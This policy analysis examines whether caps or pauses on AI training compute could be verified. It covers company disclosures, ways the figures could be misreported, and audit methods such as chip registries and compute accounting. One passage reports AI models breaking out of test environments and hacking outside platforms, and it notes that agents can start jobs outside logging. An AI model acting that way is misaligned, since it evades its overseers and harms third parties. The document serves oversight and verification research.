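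One could instead suppose that the natural deaths were really hidden catches. If the index is accurate, people would then have had to hide about 118,000 tonnes in 1993 and 33,000 in 1994, roughly ten and 25 times the recorded landings. Canadian patrols were watching the foreign fleets at the time and estimated that they caught about 2,400 tonnes in 1993. Poaching from small boats could have been several times the official figures and still have fallen far short of the amount required. A smaller hidden catch could have made the collapse worse, but the thin, starving cod suggest that it did no more than that.

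The question is more open for 1995 to 2005, because the stock was small enough for a few thousand unreported tonnes to matter and the records are poor. But the best-documented harm in those years came from a government-approved fishery. After 2005 the stock grew despite the unreported catch. "Undermined" therefore overstates the known effect of unreported fishing, and the second premise remains unproven. The evidence better supports a different criticism of the moratorium, that the government allowed too much fishing before the cod had recovered.

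## What AI companies would declare, and how the declarations could be wrong

The argument's third premise is that a pause on AI training would leave openings for misreporting like those in the cod fishery if it relied on companies' own records. Nobody has yet enforced such a pause, so there are no records from one to examine. The closest substitute is the little that companies already have to report about their compute.

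### What companies must report today

The European Union's AI Act has the most specific rule. A company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks after training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, or after the company knows that it will. The total includes the main training run, generating artificial training data, and fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a model for particular uses).

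Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company can work out the total by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved, or it can use the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND. The company does the counting in both cases, and the guidelines accept an estimate that it believes to be accurate within 30%. That is accurate enough for deciding whether a model is large, but it would be too loose for a cap on total compute, because both overruns of the cod quota were smaller than 30% and would have fallen within that margin.

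The accuracy of the chip-based method depends on the estimate of achieved speed. An Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training. In the earlier example, a run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP took 4.2 million chip-hours, assuming the chips averaged 40% of that speed. A company that assumed 30% would report 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the same run.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice also includes a standard form for documenting models. Companies that sign the code's transparency chapter use the form to record each model's training compute, training time and energy use, and to explain how they measured the compute. Regulators can request the form, but the public does not see it.

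California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses compute only to decide which companies it covers, namely developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. None of these documents has to include a compute figure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the Californian law closely.

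| Rule | Compute figure, and who works it out | Who sees the result | Highest penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act notification | The company shows that a model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice form | The company estimates each model's training compute | Regulators, on request | As above, if the company misleads the Commission |
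| California SB 53 | None; the company judges whether a model passes 10²⁶ operations | The public and the state see safety documents | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | None; same threshold | The public and a new state office see safety documents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The American penalties are small compared with what AI companies spend on compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $1 million buys about 13 minutes of computing. SB 53 also excuses a false statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

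The United States briefly had a broader rule, which covered chips as well as models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report the location and computing power of any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, which is roughly 100,000 H100s at top speed. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

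The remaining rules concern individual models, while a halt or a cap would apply to everything a company does with its chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s in 2025. If all of those chips worked on one model at 40% of top speed, they would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about four hours. A notification that a model has passed the threshold therefore accounts for about one two-thousandth of the computing the chips could do in a year at that speed.

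### The disclosure that Larsen and Dean propose

In November 2026 Larsen and Dean described a "verified compute allocation disclosure" (VCAD) that would cover a whole company. The company would compile it in three steps, and an outside auditor would then check it.

Each company would first log every job that runs on its chips and the number of chip-hours the job used. For a research job, the log would also show who owns it, when it ran, what code and data it used, and which other jobs or AI agents it started. When a model answers a customer, the company would log the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the exchange is later used for training. It would also keep the text itself, unless it has promised the customer not to store it. For those customers, the log would show how much compute they used but not what they used it for.

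In the second step, the company turns the log into percentages. It first converts its different chips into a common unit, such as the H100. The conversion rate it chooses can change the result. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s serving customers and 50,000 newer chips doing research. Research takes 50% of its compute if it counts each newer chip as two H100s, and 60% if it counts each as three.

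The company then uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. Finally, it estimates how much of its compute was idle because chips were switched off, broken, held in reserve or newly delivered. Larsen and Dean give the full split for their imaginary company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

| Use | Before | After |
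|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% | about 1% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Even this example is slightly ambiguous. Larsen and Dean describe the 2% as part of the compute that serves customers, but the first column adds up to 100% only if the 2% is separate from the 19%. They also count the 2% towards capabilities, which brings the capabilities total to 66%. Under a cap, a company and its regulator would have to agree on such details in advance.

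In the third step, the company would publish the percentages, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its conversion rates, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used.

A sample of 30 would reveal large errors more reliably than small ones. If a tenth of the compute in the sampled category belonged under capabilities, the sample would include some of it about 96% of the time. If only 2% did, the sample would miss it more than half the time. Even when the sample included a misplaced project, readers would have to recognise it from the company's own description.

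Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the figures where a false statement would have serious consequences for them. They suggest starting with the safety framework that SB 53 requires, and moving as soon as possible to financial reports or a legal duty with strong penalties. They expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers more carefully if they could be liable for them. They say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal, which they published quickly because they consider the matter urgent.

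Such a disclosure could be wrong for five reasons. The company could put work in the wrong category, leave chips out of its inventory, miscount rented or overseas compute, do work that the rules exempt but that still speeds up AI, or not know what its own staff and software are doing. Several of these can happen without anyone meaning to deceive.

### Why "capabilities" work is hard to define

The most important number in the disclosure is the share of compute used for capabilities work, which the proposal does not define precisely. Larsen and Dean count compute as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on what AI systems can do, even if it also improves safety. But their category for other research includes work with minimal effects on capabilities. They acknowledge many borderline cases, and argue that the exact definition matters little as long as companies cannot make large capability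 gains with compute outside the capabilities category.

Suppose a team builds a tool that finds mistakes in a model's reasoning. Safety staff could use it to catch the model misleading people, and engineers could use it to train a model that is better at mathematics. Under the test that counts any positive effect on capabilities, all the compute spent on the tool is capabilities work. Under the looser test, the answer depends on a forecast of how much the tool will help the engineers, and the company knows more about that than an auditor does.

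In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to write a definition that a regulator could use. They want restrictions on the activities it covers to slow AI progress substantially, even when companies adjust or redescribe their work to avoid the label. They also want reasonable experts to mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is.

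A very simple definition, counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work, would meet all three conditions. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one because it lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety and keeps models available to the public, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. They exempt "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", but each exemption creates a boundary that someone has to enforce. They suggest dropping one or both exemptions if the definition proves too hard to apply.

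They don't claim to measure whether a project will advance AI, because they consider the boundaries too fuzzy. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss useful capabilities research. They also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible.

Over-counting capabilities work makes the definition harder to exploit, but under a 15% cap, every safety project counted as capabilities work uses up part of the allowance. A company therefore has a legitimate reason, as well as a selfish one, to argue that a project is safety work, and outsiders would find it difficult to tell which reason was motivating it.

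Small changes in labeling matter more once a cap is in force. In the "after" column above, capabilities research is 19% and other research is 11%. If a stricter reviewer moved half of the other research into the capabilities category, the capabilities share would rise to 24.5%, an increase of more than a quarter. In the "before" column, the same change would raise it only from 64% to 66%.

### Missing chips

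Percentages are meaningful only if the company has counted all its chips. Suppose it lists the equivalent of one million H100s and reports that 20% of them do capabilities work. If it has left out another 100,000, all doing capabilities work, the true share is 27%. The inventory omits only 9% of the chips, but the company is doing 50% more capabilities work than it declared. Lifland therefore treats searching for hidden compute and checking the declared split as separate tasks.

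Growth alone would cause some errors. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. A company growing at that rate adds more than 5% to its compute every two weeks, so its figure for a single reporting period could vary noticeably depending on whether it counts a new chip when the chip is delivered, when it is installed or when it first runs a job.

There is good evidence that governments lose track of chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a study for the investigative non-profit C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to show that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China after years of American export controls. This is evidence against relying on sales records to find every chip. But those chips went to buyers who were not allowed to have them, so the study does not show that any American AI company has left chips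 out of its own records.

### Rented and overseas compute

Frontier AI companies rent much of their compute from cloud providers, and it is not always clear whose compute to count it as. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the example of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their own servers for their own customers. The developer earns part of the revenue but may have no control over the chips, so it may be unable to switch them to research. Epoch AI considers it debatable whether these chips should count as the developer's.

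The choice could decide whether a company meets a cap. Suppose a developer controls one million chips, of which 200,000 do capabilities research, and its cloud partners run its models on another 300,000. The research share is 20% without the partners' chips and about 15% with them, for the same research. If the developer and the cloud provider each report their own compute, some chips may also be counted twice or left out entirely.

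A company can use compute without renting chips. Lifland points out that it could use another company's model for some of its AI research, in which case the work would run on the other company's chips and probably appear there as serving customers. Verifying one company's disclosure may therefore require information from its competitors.

Compute in other countries poses another problem, because a chip's location does not determine who uses it. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that handles export controls, issued an interim rule on one version of this problem, remote access. Chinese firms that could not import advanced chips had been able to rent time on them in data centres elsewhere (Haslam 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*). Since 19 November, advanced chips have needed a licence if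 they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

To comply, a data centre operator must know who its large customers are and roughly how much compute they use. Records of this would also help an inspector find out how much compute an American company rents abroad. But the rule controls exports to Chinese users and does not require American AI companies to declare their foreign compute.

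### Exempt uses

A disclosure could label every job correctly and still understate how fast a company is advancing, because work under an exempt heading can contribute to the next model. In the example, 2% of compute serves customers and also supplies training data. The company really is using that compute to serve customers, just as the flounder crews of 2004 really were landing bycatch.

The largest exemption would come from a narrow pause that stopped big training runs but allowed all other research. Lifland warns that this would lead to a "software overhang", a stock of improved methods that a company has developed but not yet used. Progress could come in a burst when regulators allowed training again, and other companies or China might obtain the methods before then. Better records would not solve this problem, because the company's declarations would be accurate throughout. Lifland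 favours restricting research compute as well as training runs.

Idle compute needs no exemption because it does nothing, but the label is easy to get wrong. In the "after" column, idle compute is 7% of the total and all capabilities work is 20%. If the chips recorded as idle were doing capabilities research, the capabilities share would rise by about a third, to 27%.

### What the leadership does not know

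The people who sign a disclosure may believe it and still be mistaken. Larsen and Dean list deception by executives as one risk and "internal conspiracies the leadership doesn't know about" as another. They also mention Goodharting, or improving a measured number without serving the purpose behind it. Teams under pressure to reduce the capabilities share could gradually describe more of their projects as safety or product work without any one person telling a clear lie.

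AI agents make the problem harder because they can start jobs themselves. The proposed log would record which agent launched a job, so reviewers could trace the job to a person, but only if it went through the logging system. In *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Gangwar (2026) notes that AI models have already broken out of their test environments and hacked outside platforms such as Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Those incidents show that a company's software can do things its managers neither ordered nor expected, though they do not show that agents have run large amounts of unrecorded computing.

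Penalties for lying would do little to prevent errors of this kind. Under SB 53's good-faith exception, an executive who had made reasonable enquiries would probably not be liable for activity that colleagues or AI agents had concealed.

### Errors in the figures published so far

Few errors have been documented in the compute figures that AI companies have published. This is weak evidence that the figures are accurate, because companies publish few of them and outsiders can seldom check them. OpenAI, for instance, withheld GPT-4's training compute when it released the model in 2023.

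The best-known dispute concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, the company said training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which it valued at about $5.6 million. Many commentators treated the $5.6 million as the full cost of developing the model. Critics, including the research firm SemiAnalysis, answered that DeepSeek had access to tens of thousands of chips and had spent far more.

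The declared figure is plausible for the training itself. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing this total by the chip-hours gives a realistic speed of about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip. DeepSeek also stated in its report that the cost excluded earlier research and experiments. The dispute was therefore mainly about what the number covered, and a pause that counted only final training runs would lead to the same dispute.

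Outside estimates of how companies divide their compute are even less certain. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* takes its 2025 figures for Anthropic from press reports of the company's own projections, which were $4.1 billion in training spending, $4.5 billion in revenue and a 40% gross margin. Epoch AI treats the training figure as spending on compute for research and development, and infers that the compute for serving customers cost $2.7 billion.

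On those numbers, research and development took 60% of Anthropic's compute spending. But if a quarter of the $2.7 billion was spent on something other than compute, the share would be 67%. For OpenAI, Epoch AI used other reported figures and found a roughly even split in 2025. Neither estimate separates capabilities research from safety research, so neither could show whether a company was keeping to a cap.

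In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, along with measures of how much AI research AI systems do and how well people oversee AI agents. The company also explained its methods so that competitors could produce comparable figures. It called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). This suggests that outsiders could check the numbers, but Anthropic was still planning to bring in independent evaluators to monitor them when it published the snapshot.

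### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text and other data. The announcement is a small test of the third premise, because the public had to decide whether to believe a company that said it was holding back a training run.

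*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph about the delay. The paragraph gives dates and reasons but no compute figures. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) also reports the transfer of staff. The table lists the main statements beside what someone without inside access could confirm.

| What Anthropic said | What an outsider could confirm |
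|---|---|
| It moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks | Neither the original date nor the new one |
| It did so to improve security and alignment, and no incident prompted it | Later safety reports might show improvements, but not the motive |
| It is moving more than 100 technical staff from work on pushing the frontier to safety-related projects | Not directly, though many employees would know if it were false |
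| It will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | Nothing without records of which model did which work |
| It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve | Whether it releases a model |

A reader of StanislavKrym's post, writing as Archimedes, raised this difficulty by asking whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining some models and be turning to post-training, the later stages that refine a model's behaviour. The gap would then be part of the normal cycle. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would expose it if it were using the announcement as cover. A third thought Anthropic was unlikely to lose people's trust for so small a gain.

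These replies are reasonable, and Anthropic also has legal reasons to be truthful. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company began trading on the stock market on 19 November, eleven days before the announcement. American securities law lets investors sue a listed company over false statements that matter to its share price, and the damages can far exceed the $1 million available under SB 53. But a lawsuit would need evidence, most of which would be in Anthropic's own records.

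Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the postponed run's compute went to customers, to safety work or to experiments that will make the next model stronger. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend about $4.6 billion on compute and infrastructure in six weeks. The company kept serving customers during the delay, and Amodei has said that smaller-scale research continues.

Larsen and Dean's headline percentages would not settle that question, because they combine training runs and experiments. A company could postpone pretraining, give the chips to its researchers and truthfully report the same 64% for capabilities as before. The log behind the percentages would be much more informative, since it would show when each research job ran and what code and data it used. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who may be able to look at such records. For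 now, the public has only the company's word that the run did not start in November.

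## Ways to check compute without relying on the company's word

An outsider checking a company's compute figures has to find out whether the declared figures are true and whether the company declared everything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) organises its survey of possible checks around this distinction, because a check that settles one question may not help with the other. Dockside monitoring of cod had the same limit, since it covered landings but not discards.

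Suppose a company under a research cap logs a job as serving customers. An inspector checking that entry must confirm that the chips did the logged job and that the rules allow it. To check that the log is complete, the inspector must also find out what the company's known data centres did during the hours missing from the log, and whether the company has chips elsewhere.

Baker and colleagues considered rival governments that would hide violations from each other, and projects that use thousands of chips for months. Checking an American company should be easier, since a law can force it to admit inspectors. The table groups the main checks by the question they help to answer.

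| Check | Is the declaration true? | Is it complete? | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | No | Yes, for the number of chips | Needs no new technology |
| Inspection | Partly | Yes, at known sites | Usable now |
| Compute accounting | Partly | Yes, for known chips | The arithmetic is usable now; independent measurement is not ready |
| Re-running a sample of jobs | Yes | No | In development |
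| Slow links between groups of chips | Yes, for a claim that chips only serve models | No | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
| Hardware that records its own use | Yes | Yes, for chips that have it | In development |
| Power and satellite data | Only roughly | Only roughly | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes, if someone talks | Yes, if someone talks | Usable now |

### Registries and inspections

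A chip registry would list the serial number, owner and location of every advanced AI chip, and owners would update it whenever they sold, moved or scrapped one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, while secret data centres may be hard to find and a developer can split one training run across several sites.

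The registry would need sales reports from chipmakers and a first count of the chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start that count immediately, by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Inspectors should look for a sample of the registered chips in the data centres, to test whether the registry is true, and look up the serial numbers of a sample of chips from the racks, to test whether it is complete.

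No registry shows what a chip is doing, and Kondi's evidence of restricted chips reaching China suggests that sales records alone would miss some chips. Chips might eventually report their own location by replying to timed messages from trusted servers. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. However, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of the same work warns that this needs better tamper-proofing than today's chips have.

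An inspector standing beside a running server can learn almost nothing about its calculations, so inspectors also need access to logs, code and staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, which is a reasonable model for evaluators inside AI companies. Inspectors would not have to read everything, because they could start with the jobs using the most compute and audit whether those are capabilities research, as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes.

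Someone also has to decide who is qualified to inspect and who pays them. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that California had passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. Stan also describes an inquiry by METR, an independent evaluation group, into the hacking of Hugging Face. OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of AI processing that the inquiry used. A permanent audit system should not depend on the goodwill of the companies it examines, though OpenAI's payment does not mean METR's findings were biased.

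### Compute accounting

Compute accounting is the nearest equivalent to balancing a company's books. Scher and Thiergart describe three steps: a data centre records what its chips did, lets someone verify the record, and then shows that the chip-hours not covered by the record are too few for a violation.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and reports on a period of 14 days.

| Item | Chip-hours |
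|---|---|
| Available: 100,000 chips × 14 days × 24 hours | 33,600,000 |
| Declared jobs | 31,900,000 |
| Unexplained | 1,700,000, or 5% |

The gap equals about 5,060 chips missing from the log for the whole fortnight, but it could have an entirely innocent explanation, since Larsen and Dean put idle compute at 7% in their example. If 2% of the chips were spares and another 2% of the hours went to repairs, that would explain 1,344,000 chip-hours. If the company had also listed 2,000 new chips from the first day but only switched them on after a week, that would explain another 336,000. That would leave 20,000 chip-hours unexplained.

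Other gaps come from the way computers keep records. If a job crashes and restarts from an earlier point, the chips repeat some of the work, so a log of finished work will show fewer hours than were used. Baker and colleagues outline a way to account for duplicated operations. Mixed hardware causes a different problem. According to *Value Delivered*, a University of Chicago page about one of its computing clusters, the log records that a job used a GPU (the usual type of AI chip) but not which model. The total hours would still be correct, but nobody could convert them accurately into a common unit such as H100-hours.

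An auditor therefore has to ask for evidence of the spares, repairs and deliveries. If the company had none, the missing hours could matter a good deal. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 1.7 million chip-hours are about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If every report had the same gap, the missing hours would within about five weeks be enough for the earlier example of a 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP training run.

The gap is even more serious if the rule covers research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers needed only about 10²¹ FLOP, or fewer than eight H100s, to create around half of them. The missing hours would cover about 2,400 experiments of that size. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* treats accounting for more than 95% of computation as one way to stop training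 while models keep serving customers. The company in the example, at 94.9%, would just fail that test, and a company that passed it could still do a lot of small-scale research.

An auditor with a chip list and access to the logs could do this arithmetic today, but it would still rely on the company's own figure of 31.9 million declared hours. Baker and colleagues would check that figure by using power meters and other sensors to estimate independently how hard the chips worked, and by calculating how much computing the declared jobs should have needed.

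That calculation again depends on the speed the chips achieved. If the auditor believes that the chips in the earlier run of 4.2 million chip-hours could have averaged 50% of their top speed instead of 40%, the run should have taken only 3.36 million chip-hours, and a fifth of the declared time needs an explanation. Baker and colleagues list this kind of modelling among the unsolved research problems.

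### Re-running a sample of declared work

A verifier can test whether declared jobs are real by rerunning some of them. The company first records each job's inputs and outputs and commits to that record, typically by handing over a hash of each file. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and almost any change to the file changes the code. The verifier then picks jobs at random, reruns them from the recorded inputs and compares the hashes of the results with those the company handed over. For a long training run, the verifier can rerun one stretch between two saved copies of the model.

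Checking a small random sample can be enough to find false declarations. If 1% of the declared work is false, and the verifier picks 300 pieces at random, weighted by the compute they used, the chance of picking at least one false piece is about 95%. If each piece takes 100 chip-hours to check, the whole sample takes 30,000 chip-hours, which is about a thousandth of the work in the accounting example and which 90 chips could do in two weeks. But if only 0.1% of the declared work is false, the chance falls to about 26%.

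Running the same job twice does not always give the same result, because AI chips may add up numbers in a different order and round them differently. Verifiers must therefore control the order or accept a near match. They also need to run the jobs in a facility that both sides trust. The company must be sure that nobody will copy its models, and the verifier must be sure that the company hasn't rigged the machines. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order".

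*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side supply computers it trusts and that the sides compare the results under controlled conditions. The machines would have no connection to outside networks, and the verifier would draw samples from records the company had already committed to. *If you can't trust then verify* describes an auditing computer that would send out only a signed message confirming that the job was within the rules and that the inputs had reproduced the recorded output.

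Re-running cannot reveal a job that the company never declared, because the verifier has no record of it. Re-running a job also shows what it did, but not whether it was safety work or capabilities research.

### Slow links between groups of chips

Inspectors could also slow the links between groups of chips to make forbidden training impractical, instead of looking for signs of it. To train a large model, thousands of chips must constantly exchange gradients, the corrections each has calculated for the model's parameters. A chip answering customers mostly sends text out of its small group. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to everything else.

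A full set of corrections for a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter. Sending it over a link that carries 10 megabytes a second takes about five and a half hours, and 100,000 such exchanges would take more than 60 years. The same link could carry millions of words of text every second.

Scher and Thiergart think this check would probably need only minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables and watch for changes, but would not have to see any of the company's code. That makes it the technical check closest to ready, though it applies only to chips the inspectors know about.

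*Article VII*, a commentary on a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, bases the idea on the training algorithms of 2025. New methods that needed less communication between chips would weaken it. The limit also does little to stop small experiments. A group of 128 H100s would need nearly four years to complete the training run in the earlier example, but it could finish a 10²¹ FLOP experiment in less than six hours.

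### Hardware that records its own use

Chips could in principle keep a trustworthy record of their own work. Some already have security features that let only approved software start, or that keep data private while the chip processes it. But designers built those features to protect the chip's owner, and a verifier also needs protection against the owner. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current GPUs provide little information an outsider can trust. Baker and colleagues think chips with the right features could eventually allow checks with a smaller margin of error than any other method, but existing chips might need replacing.

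Attaching separate devices may be quicker. One design, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), puts a secure processor beside the AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with a declared job, or control which other chips it communicates with. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the processor would destroy the chip. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

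Network taps, another kind of add-on, copy the data passing between chips so that a verifier can check whether it matches the declared job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a method of this kind and its limits. The taps supply raw evidence of what the chips did, but other people must decide which jobs to allow, and the method does not detect undeclared chips.

Cryptographers are also working on zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a company prove a statement about a training run without revealing the model, the code or the data. A company could, for example, prove that a run stayed below a compute threshold. *Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training* lists thirteen open problems that need to be solved before this research produces a usable system.

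### Power and satellite data

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. If the rest of the server, the network and cooling together draw the same amount, 100,000 chips need about 140 megawatts when busy. If the site's electricity meter shows 15 megawatts, nearly all the chips are off or idle. A utility can supply that figure without entering the building, so meters are a good way to check compliance with a shutdown order.

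Power measurements are much less useful while the chips are running. A 5% gap in the accounts corresponds to about 7 megawatts, and a change in the weather could alter the cooling load by a similar amount. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone can reliably distinguish training from serving customers if a company is trying to disguise the training. Inspectors would have a better chance if the company gave them temporary access to its code, because they could record the pattern of power use for jobs they had already identified.

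Satellite images can show a large new building, its power lines and its cooling equipment, and thermal images can show whether it is giving off heat. Both help check whether a company has declared all its sites. But they cannot identify the chips inside or show what the chips are doing, and a building with a small cluster would look like any other office. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks.

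### Whistleblowers and interviews

People are the only source of direct evidence on every part of the problem, because an employee may know that a job has a false label or that the company rents chips under another name. Employees need a safe way to report, protection from retaliation and preferably a reward. Scher points to the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

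Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a violation when more people know about it. If 50 employees know and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a year, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. With five employees, the chance is under 10%. The 2% figure is invented, but the example shows why a large training run, which takes many engineers, is harder to conceal than a small research project. If AI agents do most of the work, fewer people may know about either.

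Interviews and signed statements are also available now. In one version, five or more employees from different divisions would regularly sign a statement that the company was doing no forbidden research. Scher considers this cheap but ineffective against a highly competent violator. It would be more useful when executives do not know what their own staff are doing, because someone would have to ask before signing.

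### The 6% estimate

Larsen and Dean argue that their basic disclosure would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They believe stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6% even under a cap. This estimate, published with their proposal for the audits, is a forecast, and nobody has measured such an error rate at an AI company.

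The forecast depends on how much auditors could limit seven ways of falsifying the figures. Larsen and Dean worry most about companies using outside compute and misclassifying capabilities research, partly because a company can do either without explicitly lying. Better meters would not prevent either. Larsen and Dean want companies to state explicitly that they are doing neither, which would at least make a later denial harder.

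How useful 6% accuracy would be depends on what the 6% is a percentage of. If it is 6% of all the company's compute, a company that declares 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%, two-fifths more than a 15% cap allows. If it is 6% of the capabilities figure, the company would be using at most about 16%. Even with the larger error, the public could tell whether a company had cut its research share from 64% to 19% or not cut it at all, but not whether it was slightly over its limit.

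Cankaya suggests a sensible standard for a verification system: evasion should be either very likely to be detected or too small to matter. By that standard, a 6% error is acceptable for a rule meant to cut research sharply, but too large for a complete ban, because a company with a million chips could use the equivalent of 60,000 for forbidden work.

### Serving existing models or allowing some training

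Specialists disagree about whether a pause should restrict chips to inference (running finished models) or also allow limited training under supervision. The first rule is simpler. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says companies should be able to prove, for example, that certain chips do inference "and not training".

Inference is easier to verify than training. Answering a customer's question is a short job that a verifier can re-run with little compute, while a training run lasts for weeks and contains most of a company's secrets. Inference can also run over slow links that would obstruct a large training run. A reply in the online discussion of Cankaya's overview therefore recommends starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

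*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes several restrictions, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, any one of which would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible. Putting them in place might take about a year, and developers would probably need at least another year to adapt, unless AI greatly sped up their research. That second year would give governments more time to develop better checks.

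The main objection to an inference-only rule is that it forbids some useful work and permits some dangerous work. Safety researchers often need to train models, which is one reason Larsen and Dean prefer to cap capabilities research. The rule would still let an AI agent write code for the next model, or a model generate examples for later training, because both are inference. An inspector could correctly confirm that a company was training nothing while its agents built up the software overhang that Lifland warns about.

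To prevent that, someone would have to examine what the models were writing. Many AI companies already run automatic filters that look for forbidden uses, and Scher thinks adding AI research to those uses would be fairly easy. Proving to an outside inspector that the filters covered every chip would be much harder.

If a company is allowed to do some training, inspectors must examine code and data as well. Scher suggests giving them the narrower task of reviewing training on large known clusters for important new methods. A secret research team might develop such a method on a few chips, but it would need a big cluster to get the full benefit, and inspectors could discover the method there.

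Inference-only rules suit a short emergency halt because inspectors could enforce them sooner and everyone would understand what counts as a breach. However, research can continue under the label of inference, which matters more the longer a pause lasts. The case for supervised training with checks on research therefore grows stronger over time.

### Twenty-eight ways to verify limits on research

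Scher's survey covers the harder problem of verifying a ban on certain kinds of AI research. It lists 28 measures in four groups: eight for finding covert projects, twelve for companies that inspectors already know about, five for monitoring declared chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. For example, national leaders could announce that secret AI research is a serious offence even if a superior orders it.

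Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against secret projects. Known companies would mostly face automatic checks. An AI system could read all their research code and report only suspected violations, so human inspectors would rarely see trade secrets. The inspectors would still have to make sure that the system reviewed all the code and that nobody could fool it.

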